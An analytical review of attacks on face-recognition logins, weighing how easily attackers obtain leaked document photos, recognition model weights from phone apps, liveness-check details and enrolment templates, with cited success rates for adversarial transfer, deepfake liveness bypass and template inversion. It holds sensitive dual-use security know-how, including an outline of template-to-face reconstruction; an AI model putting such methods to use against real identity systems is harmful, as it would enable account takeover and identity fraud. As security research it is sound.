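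The licence scans also include some people whose photographs are otherwise hard to find. Someone who has never posted a picture may still have shown a licence at a rental desk. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, told KrebsOnSecurity that the service could expose people fleeing domestic violence and people in witness protection. Each record also links a face to a name, so the attacker does not have to work out who is in the picture, but still has to find out where that person has an account.

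IDScan.net's collection held pictures that a bank might compare with a selfie, although it was not any bank's enrolment database. A bank could therefore guard its own records perfectly and still have its customers' enrolled images leak from a car-rental company's supplier. This could happen even if Premise 2 is true and only system engineers and database administrators can reach the enrolment database.

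Other companies also have such collections. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*, reports that Krebs has found more than two dozen identity-verification companies that store scanned documents, often by default. Businesses that use these companies often have to pay extra to keep the documents from being stored.

How hard it is to get the enrolled image depends on how the system enrols people. If the system takes its own picture and keeps it private, an outsider usually has to break into the enrolment database to get it, so the image is not the easiest thing to obtain. If the system relies on a document photo, the enrolled image may be easier to get than the model, at least when the target's licence or passport is in a leaked collection.

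## The recognition model and its weights

A leaked licence scan gives an attacker the victim's face but not the recognition model. Under premise 4, the model is still easier to get than the defence because, as Wang and colleagues note, there are "numerous public pretrained models and commercial APIs".

### Four things an attacker may have

"Having the model" can mean at least four things:

| What the attacker has | What they can do with it | Do plentiful public models supply it? |
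|---|---|---|
| The deployed weights | Adjust a picture against the exact model and check the result before trying to log in | No |
| The public model that the operator downloaded | The same, if the operator left the model unchanged | Yes, if the attacker knows which model it is |
| The architecture only | Train a model of the same design | Partly, since researchers publish many designs |
| A substitute trained elsewhere | Prepare a picture and hope that it also works on the real model | Yes |

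An operator that starts from a public model may well change it. Nearly half of the respondents in Grosse and colleagues' survey train other people's models further, and Kilany and Mahfouz point out that designers may have trained a deployed model specifically to resist adversarial examples. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that publishers of models often leave out the "head", a final layer that the model needs only during training. An attacker doesn't need the head, because the rest of the model computes the embeddings. But a company that trains the model further has to start with a new one, so two companies that adapt the same public model will probably end up with different weights.

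### How often companies run a known model

Researchers who attack face recognition have long assumed that companies reuse models. In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) assumed that the attacker has the exact model, because app developers rarely train their own. They argued that developers lack the labelled photographs and expertise, so they use a well-known model with published weights or buy one from a specialist. The paper gives no figures to support this.

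A year later, *Do Not Return Similarity* (Tan and Zhou, 2019) did offer one. Face-recognition engineers had told Tan and Zhou that over 80% of mainstream products came from ten companies, including the Chinese firms SenseTime and Megvii. An attacker could therefore work out which product a system used, buy it and extract the model. The figure is now seven years old and second-hand, and it probably describes the Chinese market. It also supports a different claim from premise 4. If ten companies supply most of the market, few models are in use, but they are commercial products, not free downloads.

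Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how often Android apps reuse the same models. They collected 46,753 apps from one US and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. They compared the digital fingerprints of the encrypted model files and found that only 22% of these models were unique to one app. One liveness model appeared in 81 apps, and one face-detection model in 77.

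When two apps contain the same model file, anyone who gets it from one app also has the deployed weights of the other. On Google Play, 75% of the encrypted models were unique to one app, compared with only 19% on 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store. In 2020, a criminal attacking a Chinese loan app was therefore much more likely to find its model in another app than one attacking an American app.

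Buying the model was possible but expensive. Sun and colleagues report that Face++, Megvii's recognition platform, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline on any number of devices. That is a lot to pay for access to one account, but perhaps not to thousands. They also found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence, including one shared by 12 companies, and suspected that many of these uses were illegal, which would mean that commercial models also reach people who never paid for them.

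Some newer evidence on cloud services comes from Paik and Hwang, who observe that several recognition services run on Amazon Rekognition or Tencent Cloud, and that the provider each service uses is usually public knowledge.

None of these studies counts the logins that run an unmodified public recognition model, which is the most important number for premise 4. They also don't establish which public models companies use commercially, whether the licences allow it, or how often one vendor sells another's algorithm under its own name. A company that respects a research-only licence cannot put the model into its product, however easy it is to download. If such reselling is common, fewer distinct models are in use than the number of vendors suggests.

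### Models inside phone apps

An app that recognises faces on the phone must include its model, so anyone who installs the app receives a copy. What they can learn from the copy depends on whether they can read it.

Attackers can often extract a model from the app that contains it. Sun and colleagues found that 602 of the 1,468 apps they studied, or 41%, stored their models unencrypted. Only 26% of those on Google Play protected their models, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 study with similar results, in which researchers recovered 211 models from 16,500 Google Play apps. Developers had encrypted 19.2% of the models and obfuscated 39.2%, which means disguising a model's structure without encrypting the file.

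Sun and colleagues also tried to recover encrypted models by running apps on their own phones. Of the 82 apps they tried, they got the machine-learning function to start in 29 and obtained a model from 18. They report this as 66%, but 18 is 62% of 29 and only 22% of 82. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a later paper on recovering models from compiled programs, repeats the 66% as if it applied to protected apps in general.

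The low figure may understate the risk. Many of the apps that would not start were loan or banking apps that required a local bank account. The researchers did not have one, but a local criminal might. Because many apps shared models, the 18 successes affected 347 apps.

These may not have been the models an impostor most needs. The paper describes 15 of the extracted models. Two check liveness, six find or track a face in the picture, and the rest do jobs such as applying camera filters or reading identity cards. None of the 15 is labelled "face recognition", though the paper elsewhere lists recognition among the functions of the extracted models. In the wider survey, 872 apps had liveness-detection software and only 294 had face-recognition software.

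This fits many logins, in which the phone checks that the person is live and a server compares the face. An attacker who takes such an app apart may find the liveness model but no recognition model. If the liveness check counts as part of the defence, these apps reverse the order in premise 4.

Newer studies suggest that on-device models are still exposed. *NeuroDeX* describes an automated tool, DeMistify, that extracts models from apps and successfully ran 82.73% of them. *THEMIS* (2025) proposes a tool that lets owners watermark their models so that they can later prove theft. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests, this tool watermarked the models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%). Because the tool works on apps after their release, it must be able to reach a model inside an app to rewrite it, so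 the 81% is a rough, indirect measure of how many models were accessible. Neither figure is specific to face recognition.

However, Nayan and colleagues found that well-known research tools for both extraction and defence often did worse on real models than their papers had reported. Many other projects had published no code, or the team could not get them to work. Huang and colleagues add that theft is difficult when a developer uses custom encryption or unusual software. Developers who leave the model file unprotected seem to pose a greater danger than sophisticated attacks.

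Huang and colleagues also describe the best evidence for premise 4. In an attack called Smart App Attack, researchers identified the public model that an app's developers had probably started from, used it to build a model similar to the app's, and prepared adversarial examples with that second model. These fooled 38 of 53 Android apps, so a public model can be useful to an attacker even after a company has trained it further. However, the researchers tested only apps whose developers had adapted an existing model, and the result covers AI apps in general, not face logins.

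### How far encryption and secure hardware help

Encryption protects a model while it is stored, but the phone has to decrypt the model to use it, and the attacker owns the phone. In 12 of Sun and colleagues' 15 examples, the decrypted model was still in memory after the app had finished using it.

Obfuscation has a similar weakness, since the disguised model must still give the right answers. DynaMO, one of the stronger methods that Huang and colleagues review, reduced the extractable share of weights from 98.76% to 52.52% but increased memory use by 28.1%. Another method, MMGuard, ties the model to its app, so a stolen copy does not work without the app's key. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and made them take 50% to 69% longer to initialise. But the check runs on the attacker's phone, where the attacker can study it and perhaps remove it.

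Secure hardware is more promising because it runs some or all of the model in a part of the chip that the phone's owner cannot read. With NNSplitter, a design that keeps only 0.002% of the weights there, the accuracy of a stolen copy fell to 10%.

Few apps seem to use such designs. Secure areas have little memory and cannot easily use the graphics processor, on which 54% of the apps in Sun and colleagues' study relied. Newer designs can use such processors, but Huang and colleagues say that phones still lack a widely adopted system that developers can use without extra work. Apple can run Face ID inside its Secure Enclave because it makes both the phone and the software, whereas a bank has no such control over the many makes of Android phone its app must run on. When Sun and colleagues warned 12 companies about leaking models, five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way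 to protect the models.

The simplest way to protect the recognition model is to keep it on a server, so that customers never receive a copy. It is then about as hard for an outsider to get the deployed weights as it is to get a defence that runs on the same server.

Protecting the weights does not stop an attacker who works with a different model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on attacks and defences for models that run on devices. Half of the defences addressed the theft of intellectual property, such as models. None addressed adversarial examples, which were the subject of about a third of the attack papers.

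### Why a picture made on one model can fool another

Researchers call this effect transfer. For a small change to a picture, its influence on the match is roughly

change in similarity ≈ g · δ

Here δ lists the changes to the pixels, and g, the gradient, lists how strongly each pixel affects the similarity to the victim under a particular model. An attacker with the weights can calculate g and choose a δ that points the same way. With a substitute, the attacker can calculate only the substitute's gradient. For a change of the same overall size, this gives

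gain with the substitute ≈ gain with the real weights × cosine between the two gradients

If that cosine is 0.2, the attacker gets a fifth of the gain. Random noise would achieve almost nothing, because in a picture with thousands of pixels, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles.

An attack can succeed with a fifth of the similarity gain it would get from the real weights. With those weights, MTADV raised the cosine similarity between its picture and the target image to about 0.84 under CurricularFace, which accepts anything above 0.14. If the similarity between two strangers starts near zero, a fifth of that gain is about 0.17, just above the threshold. Real models are not linear, so this is only a guide, but it shows why an attack that continues well past the threshold on the substitute has a better chance on the real model than one that stops there.

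The gradients agree to some extent because both models have learned the same task from similar photographs. Tan and Zhou observed that the embeddings of different models are partly aligned, so an attacker can to some degree use one model in place of another. Each model also has quirks, and a picture that exploits the substitute's quirks will fail on other models. Attackers therefore often prepare a picture on several models at once, which favours changes that work on all of them.

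The quality of the substitute matters as well. Tang and colleagues tested impersonation against a network with 101 layers, using substitutes of varying quality:

| Substitute | Success on the real model |
|---|---|
| Same depth, similar amount of training data | 24.6% |
| About half the depth | 16.8% |
| About a tenth of the training data | 14.5% |
| About a hundredth of the training data | 7.1% |

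Tang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on less data draws looser boundaries around each person, so a picture just inside a loose boundary may fall outside the tighter one of a better model. *FACESEC* found that knowing the architecture usually helped an attacker more than knowing the training data. The two results are compatible because *FACESEC* tested whether the attacker had the same data as the target, while Tang and colleagues tested how much data the attacker had.

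### The 2018 attack on commercial systems

Tang and colleagues attack commercial systems without querying them, using a substitute model tuned to two faces, the attacker's and the victim's. They blend photographs of the two people and train the substitute so that the embedding moves steadily from one face to the other as the blend changes. They believe a well-trained commercial model behaves the same way.

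The 62% success rate mentioned earlier was against a SenseTime product trained on 20 million photographs of a million people. The researchers trained four substitute models on three million photographs each. They estimate that training all four took less than a fifth of the computing time needed to train SenseTime's model. They also attacked three online services, succeeding 69% of the time against Face++, 74% against ColorReco and 85% against FaceVisa. They compare these rates with about 20% for the standard method, but that figure seems to come from tests on their own models.

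These numbers are impressive for an attacker who never had the model, but they come from small tests. The tests used about 100 pairs of photographs per service, drawn from only ten pairs of people. The paper also assumes that the attackers know the type of network and roughly how many layers it has. They submitted image files directly, with no camera or liveness check.

The attacker also has to retrain the substitutes for each victim, and everyone in the impersonation tests had at least 100 photographs in the researchers' collection. The commercial models are now eight years old, so these success rates are weak evidence about current products.

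### What newer attacks can do

At CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, Zhou, Yin and colleagues presented an attack that does not need many photographs of the victim. It further trains one public model on a public collection of faces and keeps copies from different stages of the training. It does the same with a model that starts from random weights. The attack then alters each picture to fool all these copies together, while disturbing their internal calculations to make this harder. A change that still works under these conditions is less likely to depend on one model's quirks.

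They used a small model called MobileFace as the starting point and tested the pictures on other models, with photographs from LFW, a standard collection of faces. "Hardened" models are ones that their makers trained to resist adversarial examples:

| Model under attack | Basic attack | Best older attack tested | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 73.4% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| FaceNet | 7.5% | 32.9% | 90.8% |
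| IR152 | 5.3% | 18.4% | 67.7% |
| MobileFace, hardened | 10.9% | 38.6% | 71.6% |
| IRSE50, hardened | 4.5% | 18.2% | 66.4% |
| IR152, hardened | 2.5% | 10.6% | 55.4% |
| FaceNet, hardened | 2.8% | 10.2% | 42.6% |

The basic attack worked nearly three times out of four on IRSE50 but only about once in twenty on IR152. The new method narrows this difference but does not remove it. Some models resemble each other more than others do, and an attacker who does not know the target model cannot tell in advance how close the match will be.

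The new attack, starting from FaceNet, succeeded against six other models 77% to 89% of the time. Its success rate against CurricularFace was 89.3%, while MTADV, with the real weights and the enrolled image, reached 100%. Lacking the weights seems to lower the attack's success rate by about 11 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different photographs and thresholds, and Zhou, Yin and colleagues let pixels change by up to about 4% of their range instead of 3%.

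Other test conditions also favored the attacker. Zhou, Yin and colleagues set each threshold so that one in 1,000 comparisons between strangers would pass, ten times as many as NIST allows. Their attack is designed to match the photograph it started from, so they did not show how well it works when the enrolled image is a different photograph. All the models were public research models, and the pictures never passed through a camera.

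Huang and colleagues consider attacks that depend on controlling the input less practical on phones, because the phone's user normally controls what the camera sees. That objection is weaker for impersonation, since an impostor can log in on their own phone and control the camera themselves. But if the app accepts only live video, the impostor still needs a way to feed it the altered picture.

### What the real weights still add

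Against an undefended model that receives image files directly, an attacker with a good substitute model can now do most of what the real weights would allow. This supports the low rank that Wang and colleagues give the model, though for a different reason from theirs. The weights that a bank keeps on its own server may be hard to get, but the attacker can often manage without them.

Evidence about defences weakens this conclusion. Hardening FaceNet cut the new attack's success rate from 90.8% to 42.6%. Older impersonation attacks mostly failed against the winning system in the IJCB competition, and Zhou, Yin and colleagues did not test their method on that system.

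With the real weights, an attacker can also test a picture in private and keep changing it until it works, before the bank sees any attempt. An attacker with only a substitute model can't tell whether the picture works on the real system until they try to log in. Tang and colleagues give the example of a cash machine that warns the card holder after one failed attempt, which could end the attack at once.

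Where the system allows more attempts, even poor transfer can be dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 6.10% chance, the lower of the two impersonation rates against the IJCB winner, the attacker's chance of getting in within the ten attempts that NIST permits would be

1 − 0.939¹⁰ ≈ 0.47

Attempts with the same two faces are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure is probably lower for most victims. Still, a success rate that looks harmless in a competition could be a serious problem for a bank that allows ten tries.

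## The defence modules

Wang and colleagues rank the defence as harder to get than the model because, under premise 4, companies have not agreed on a common defence, so each one is probably custom-made. This argument is much stronger for some kinds of defence than for others.

### What an attacker would need to know

*Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sorts commercial liveness checks by what the user has to provide: a single photo, a short silent video, a video of the user reading out random digits, or a video of the user blinking or turning their head on request. An attacker would want to know which actions the check can request, whether it compares lip movements with the voice, and whether a server repeats the check after the phone has run it.

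An attacker who controls the phone or computer can send the liveness check a prepared video instead of live camera footage, which researchers call injection. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for such videos that Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan, developed for browser logins. Rather than analysing the face, the detector requests changes to the camera's picture size and frame rate and measures the response, because software that imitates a camera tends to respond differently from real hardware. To evade the detector, an attacker would need to know which responses it treats as suspicious.

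An attacker usually needs access to a noise filter such as PIN or DiffPure to beat it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out that faint changes across a whole picture are hard to print and to capture with a camera, so an attacker would usually have to inject such a picture. A good injection detector could therefore block many adversarial examples even without a filter.

A hardened model's defence is part of its weights, not a separate module, because its makers include adversarial examples in the training data. Kilany and Mahfouz note that this can help against the same kind of attack. Anyone who gets the model also gets the defence, so it makes no sense to rank one above the other. An attacker without the weights would want to know which attacks the makers trained against, since a different kind might still work.

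### Different defences, common tests

Liveness checks have no common design, but they do have a common test. ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard, covers how laboratories test a check and report the results. iBeta, an American laboratory that tests to this standard, publishes its own rules for passing:

| Level | Time per type of fake | Materials | Fakes that may succeed | Genuine users the check may reject |
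|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | Up to $30, from an ordinary home or office | None | 15% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 days | Up to $300, such as resin or latex masks | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | 7 days | Hyper-realistic masks and special settings | 5% | 10% |

A Level 1 pass is fairly strong evidence about cheap fakes. iBeta tries six types, aiming for 150 attempts with each, and none of these 900 attempts may succeed. If the attempts are independent and such fakes really work 0.33% of the time, a product's chance of passing is only

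(1 − 0.0033)⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An attacker who reads this will probably not waste time on household fakes.

If the vendor agrees, iBeta also publishes a letter with the product's name, version and level. The public list includes liveness checks from Amazon, Microsoft and Persona, and about 30 letters from the first seven months of 2026. Some letters also give details such as the device, the algorithm version (FacePAD v2.5.3) and the test dates, as in the letter for Iris ID (iBeta, 2025). The list does not show how a product works or which banks use it, and iBeta says that a pass does not certify the product.

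Injection attacks have only recently had their own standards. Anyone can buy the European specification, CEN/TS 18099, for 1,250 Swedish kronor, according to *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), a page from Sweden's standards body, SIS. iBeta now tests against it, and an ISO standard should follow in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). NIST's latest guidelines also include requirements for injection detection. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services under those guidelines, has published criteria that assessors can check, Biometric Update reports.

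These documents standardise the tests but let companies choose the mechanism, so Wang and colleagues are still right that no common defence exists. However, an attacker can learn from the documents what a product has had to withstand and what its test left out. Li and colleagues attacked a German liveness service that had passed tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3, which covers fakes shown to a camera. They sent deepfakes straight to the service, and 84% succeeded.

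### Defences that companies buy

The next step in premise 4, that companies without a common defence will have custom-made ones, seems mostly wrong for liveness checks in phone apps. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, searched 43,422 Android apps from May 2021 and found 2,213 that record a face on the phone and verify it on a server. Of these, 95.3% used at least one of 14 leading software kits, from suppliers such as Alibaba, SenseTime and FaceTec. Alibaba's kit was in 475 apps.

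Most of these kits include a liveness check, so an attacker who understands one kit knows part of the defence of many apps. But all but 78 of the 2,213 apps came from a Chinese app store, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

*Living a Lie* (2024) describes a similar problem in face-recognition kits. More than half of the 18 kits it studied had weak security, mostly in the liveness check. The weaknesses affected about 40% of the 802 apps it found using such kits.

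Even a company that builds its own defence can use public parts. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) built a liveness check around two deepfake detectors whose weights anyone can download. Only the thresholds and the rules for combining the scores were their own.

Wang and colleagues mainly had in mind defences against adversarial examples, and none of these studies counted noise filters or hardened models. Premise 4 may be right about those defences, and it also has some support for injection detection. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues say companies already widely use methods like theirs, but they found no earlier study that explained one in detail.

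### The part that runs on the phone

Zhang and colleagues report that most of the kits run a first liveness check on the phone, because sending every video to a server would be expensive and raise privacy concerns. The server should then check again, but some kits left this step out.

In 2021, for example, the app of the American financial company USAA asked the user to blink, but its server did not check liveness. An attacker who could tamper with the app needed only one photograph of the customer. In eight of the 12 leading apps that Zhang and colleagues describe, the server did not make sure that the face that passed the liveness check was also the face it compared with the customer's record. The researchers analysed more than 80 apps and found every one vulnerable to at least one attack. The companies had fixed all the flaws described in the paper by the time it appeared.

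An attacker needed to know how the phone and the server divided the work to find these flaws, but did not need to understand the liveness model. Much of that division could be learned from the app, so the defence in these apps was probably easier to learn about than a recognition model on the server.

### What a service's answers reveal

When a check runs on a server, an attacker cannot read its code but can still learn from its responses. Li and colleagues tested six large Chinese suppliers, which they call BD, TC, HW, CW, ST and iFT. They submitted normal videos and videos with one particular fault, and compared how often each kind passed. If the faulty videos passed about as often as the normal ones, the supplier was probably not checking for that fault.

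The researchers found that none of the six suppliers checked whether a video's frames followed on from one another. BD advertised a check that the lips matched the speech, yet it accepted videos in which the lips did not move. According to the suppliers' public documents, only BD and TC looked for deepfakes.

They then made deepfakes from a single photograph of each victim:

| What the check requires | Suppliers tested | Highest success rates |
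|---|---|---|
| A photo | 5 | Over 95% at CW and iFT, 78% at BD, 56% at TC |
| A silent video | 5 | Over 90% at CW, over 40% at each of the others |
| Spoken digits | 4 | Over 60% at BD |
| Movements on request | 2 | 80% at HW |

CW was the only supplier that properly checked whether the lips matched the digits, and the ordinary fakes all failed its spoken check. After learning why, the researchers made fakes with matching lips and concluded that the service was still at high risk.

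The researchers used what they learned from these experiments to raise one method's success rate against BD's silent-video check from 22% to 92%, without ever seeing BD's code. That gain of 70 percentage points is nearly as large as the 75 points gained from access to the PIN filter in Wang and colleagues' tests. Against TC, however, the same improvements raised the rate only from 5% to 20%.

The researchers also used consenting volunteers' accounts to attack four apps whose makers used such services, including an airline's app, and all four attacks succeeded. They could not fully bypass a demonstration app from another supplier, which did check that the frames followed on from one another, but they lowered its confidence that a video was fake from 0.99 to about 0.5.

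The exact rates deserve some caution. BD accepted only 25% of the genuine silent videos, which no business could tolerate, so the test videos were probably unlike the ones real customers record. The services have also had more than four years to improve.

Firc and colleagues ran a more recent experiment, though on their own system and not a commercial one. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions. In 72 of these, public face-swapping software made them look like someone else. The system missed two of the attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions.

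Asking for random gestures made the deepfake detector much more accurate. While the volunteers sat still, it gave an attack a more suspicious score than a genuine session 88% of the time. When the researchers averaged its scores over several gestures, this rose to 99%. Li and colleagues had found that random requests added little security, but most of the services they tested had no deepfake detector. A live deepfake can turn its head when asked, so the request is useful mainly if a detector then checks the image for errors.

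When volunteers covered part of their face with a hand, the detector had more trouble with one of the two face-swapping programs than when the volunteers sat still. This may be because that program had a feature for handling objects in front of the face, but the researchers did not test it with the feature switched off. An attacker who knows which gestures a service uses could choose software that handles them well.

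### The Persona code exposure

In February 2026, three researchers reported finding readable code from Persona, an identity-verification company that Discord had used. Gioino (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that nearly 2,500 files were accessible and showed Persona comparing faces with watch lists.

Persona confirmed the exposure but disputed its importance. Harris (2026), the company's director of security, explains in its *Post-incident review* that a test site had exposed source maps, files that turn compressed web code back into the readable form its programmers wrote. The code was Persona's front end, which every visitor's browser downloads anyway. Harris writes that it contained no passwords or customer data, and that fraud detection runs on the company's servers. The test site was less than two weeks old when the researchers published their findings, and Persona took it down the same day.

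The incident is weak evidence that details of defences leak. The files may have shown outsiders what kinds of checks Persona offers. According to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), Persona has 269 possible checks, and the company says no customer uses them all. But none of these accounts shows that the code revealed how the liveness model works or what its thresholds are.

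Persona has an interest in playing the incident down, and one detail in Harris's account suggests that front-end code has some value to an attacker. The company makes this code hard to read so that outsiders cannot easily work out its fraud-detection signals. It would have little reason to do this if the code revealed nothing about them.

### What secrecy still buys

Harris describes the disguised code as one layer of defence, which Persona does not rely on as a primary control. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. It holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A company can replace a stolen key quickly but may need months to replace a design.

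Liveness checks fit this principle badly because they have nothing quite like a key. Random requests come closest. If a check asks for four random digits, a recording made in advance has a one in 10,000 chance of containing the right ones, even if the attacker knows exactly how the check works. But a live deepfake can say any digits, so the random code offers no protection against it.

The clues that a detector uses also differ in how useful they remain once attackers know about them. The name that a camera reports to the browser is a poor clue, because attackers can change it. In 74% of the attack sessions that Kurmankhojayev and colleagues collected, the name did not identify the software, often because someone had removed or disguised it. The researchers therefore left it out of their detector. Response time may remain useful for longer. In Firc and colleagues' tests, attackers typically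 took about a second longer than genuine users to complete a request, partly because the computer needed time to create the fake. An attacker who knows about this delay still needs a faster system to avoid it. However, response time is too weak a clue to use alone, since it ranked an attack above a genuine session only 73% of the time.

Disclosure should weaken a camera protected by the phone's secure hardware much less, but Zhang and colleagues say that most phones lack such a camera. It weakens noise filters most, since DiffPure's protection depended almost entirely on secrecy.

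Secrecy is most useful for checks that run on a server. Zhang and colleagues could study these only by submitting videos and watching the results. A bank can limit the number of attempts at its login, but the limit helps less if the same check is for sale, as it was in Li and colleagues' study.

Frequent updates can also make an attacker's knowledge outdated. iBeta tested version 2.4.2 of Iris ID's algorithm in July 2025 and version 2.5.3 in December. But updates do not always help. Zhang and colleagues found a way around WeChat's fix for the flaw they had reported, and it took three rounds to fix it fully. A company can change a check on its server without telling anyone, but it has to send each new version of an app to all its users, including any attackers.

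## The enrolment database

Wang and colleagues rank the enrolment database as the hardest component to get because, under premise 2, only system engineers and database administrators can reach it on the production server. The protection this restriction gives depends on what the operator stores in the database and how many other copies exist.

### What a thief would find

A system may store up to five kinds of data:

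| Contents | What they give an attacker |
|---|---|
| Photographs | The enrolled images themselves, usable against any model |
| Plain templates | Embeddings, which the attacker can turn back into faces with some access to the model |
| Protected templates | Scrambled embeddings, whose value depends on the scheme and on whether its secrets leaked too |
| Identities | A list of who is enrolled |
| Thresholds | How close a picture has to be |

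Early systems stored photographs, but most now store templates. *LBFTI* gives legal reasons for the change. EU law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and Chinese rules in force since June 2025 forbid keeping face photographs unless a law requires it or the person separately consents.

The list of identities may be as useful to an attacker as the faces, because it shows whose photographs to look for. The threshold matters less because MTADV passes it by a wide margin.

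Templates are not anonymous even without names. A face-recognition model produces similar embeddings for different photographs of the same person, so a thief with unprotected templates from two companies that use the same model could find the customers they share without seeing any faces.

### The live store and its copies

Premise 2 describes the live store, the database that the system consults at each login. The store must be on the production server or on a machine connected to it, but copies of the data can exist elsewhere. Most operators make backups. Developers may copy real records to a test server because invented ones don't behave like real faces, analysts may export records for a report, and a supplier may keep pictures that it was only meant to process.

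Each copy of the enrolment database has its own location and group of people who can open it. A bank may let only three administrators open the live database but send a nightly backup to a storage account that thirty people can read. In 2019, hackers stole travellers' photographs that a US Customs and Border Protection contractor had copied to its own network.

Even a five-year-old backup is still useful to an attacker, because customers can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for a well-run live store but much less plausible for the data as a whole. It does not apply to systems like Face ID, which have no central store.

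### From a stolen template to a face

A thief who finds photographs can use them at once. A thief who finds plain templates has only lists of numbers, and a camera or a login page accepts pictures. Template inversion closes this gap. It usually works as follows:

1. The attacker obtains templates from the database.
2. They run many public photographs of other people through the same recognition model and record the embedding of each.
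3. They train a generator, a network that produces pictures, to turn each embedding back into a face.
4. They give the generator a stolen template, and it produces a face to submit to the system.

The face's embedding only has to be within the threshold distance of the stolen template, so the face does not have to be a perfect copy of the enrolled image. A template has about 512 numbers, while even a small colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152. Very many pictures therefore have nearly the same embedding, and the attacker needs only one of them.

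Some attacks skip training and search through the faces that an existing generator can produce. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) compares several methods and tests each reconstructed face with a recognition model that was not used to make it. This precaution is sensible because a picture may succeed only by exploiting one model's quirks.

### How well inversion works

*LBFTI* trains separate generators for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, then blends the results into one face. The researchers trained it on a public collection of 70,000 photographs and tested it on LFW. They set the threshold to accept one in 1,000 strangers:

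| Model that made the templates | Model that judged the faces | Matched the enrolled image | Matched other photographs of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | ArcFace | 99.92% | 95.09% |
| ArcFace | ElasticFace | 99.37% | 94.08% |
| ElasticFace | ElasticFace | 98.71% | 74.34% |
| ElasticFace | ArcFace | 95.87% | 74.12% |

The third column applies to an attacker who returns to the system that leaked, because that system compares the face with the stolen template. The last column is closer to an attack on another organisation, where the victim enrolled with a different photograph. Three older methods reached only 63% to 70% on that test with ArcFace, so the progress is recent. The new method's rate fell to about 33% on AgeDB, a collection with large differences in age, pose and lighting.

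According to *LBFTI*, the attacker only needs to query the model and receive full embeddings. The training method makes this doubtful. It repeatedly measures how far the embedding of the reconstructed face is from the original template, and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference. This normally requires gradients from the recognition model, and therefore its weights. The paper rules out access to gradients but does not explain how to train the generator without them. Its results may describe an attacker who has a copy of the model.

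Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, avoid this problem by using a free image generator that already turns embeddings from one public recognition model into realistic portraits. They train a small network to translate the target model's embeddings into ones this generator can use. The training requires only both models' embeddings of the same photographs, which an attacker can get by querying the models.

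The researchers trained the translator on about 63,000 photographs and tested it on 1,000 pictures of people who were not in the training data. They checked the resulting faces with four other recognition models, each set to accept 1% of strangers. When the templates came from a model called IRSE50, the four models accepted 83.7% of the faces on average, with individual rates from 65.7% to 99.2%. For templates from a second model, IR152, the average was 77.2%.

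These templates came from sharp, studio-quality portraits. With small LFW pictures, the average for IRSE50 dropped to 63.3%. Both studies also used looser thresholds than NIST allows, and the researchers submitted the faces as files instead of showing them to a camera.

### Why the database and the model are worth more together

Han and colleagues also gave the stolen templates to the image generator without using the translator. Only 7.5% of the faces generated from IRSE50 templates passed. Query access to the model that made the templates therefore raised the pass rate by about 76 percentage points.

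An attacker without such access might do better than 7.5% by guessing which public model the company started from. If the company runs a public model unchanged, the attacker can download it and needs nothing from the company except the stolen database. But if the company trains its own model and never reveals full embeddings, its stolen templates are much less useful.

The combination also allows large-scale attacks. The attacker trains the translator once. Each face then takes 2.6 seconds on a single graphics processor, so a million templates would take about 30 days. By contrast, the method that Tang and colleagues used against commercial systems needs new training and many photographs for every victim.

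There is also a simpler way to use the two together. Someone who has the templates and can compute embeddings can apply the acceptance rule on their own computer, where no limit on failed logins exists. Suppose that the system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000, the most that NIST permits. If the attacker compares one customer's template with 70,000 unrelated photographs, the expected number of accidental matches is

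70,000 × 1/10,000 = 7

The attacker would then have about seven unaltered photographs of strangers that the system accepts as this customer, without training a generator. The number would vary between customers, because some faces resemble more people than others. The attacker would still have to get a photograph past the liveness check. Even so, a false match rate that is safe at a login page that limits attempts is not safe once the templates have leaked.

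Operators can make inversion harder by splitting each template between servers, so that one break-in yields only part of it. Partial templates can still be inverted, though less reliably. When Han and colleagues discarded more than 70% of the numbers in each template, one judge still accepted 32.5% of the reconstructed faces, compared with 76.1% for complete templates.

### Template protection and the token

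Template protection is meant to make a stolen template useless. The system transforms each embedding before storing it, and transforms the new embedding the same way at login. A good scheme should be hard to reverse and should barely affect accuracy. It should also let the operator cancel a leaked template and issue a new one, and should prevent a thief from telling that two templates belong to the same person.

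Many schemes mix the embedding with a different secret for each user. *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing* (Atighehchi, Ghammam and colleagues, 2019) calls this secret a token and gives a random key, a seed and a password as examples. The operator cancels a template by changing the token.

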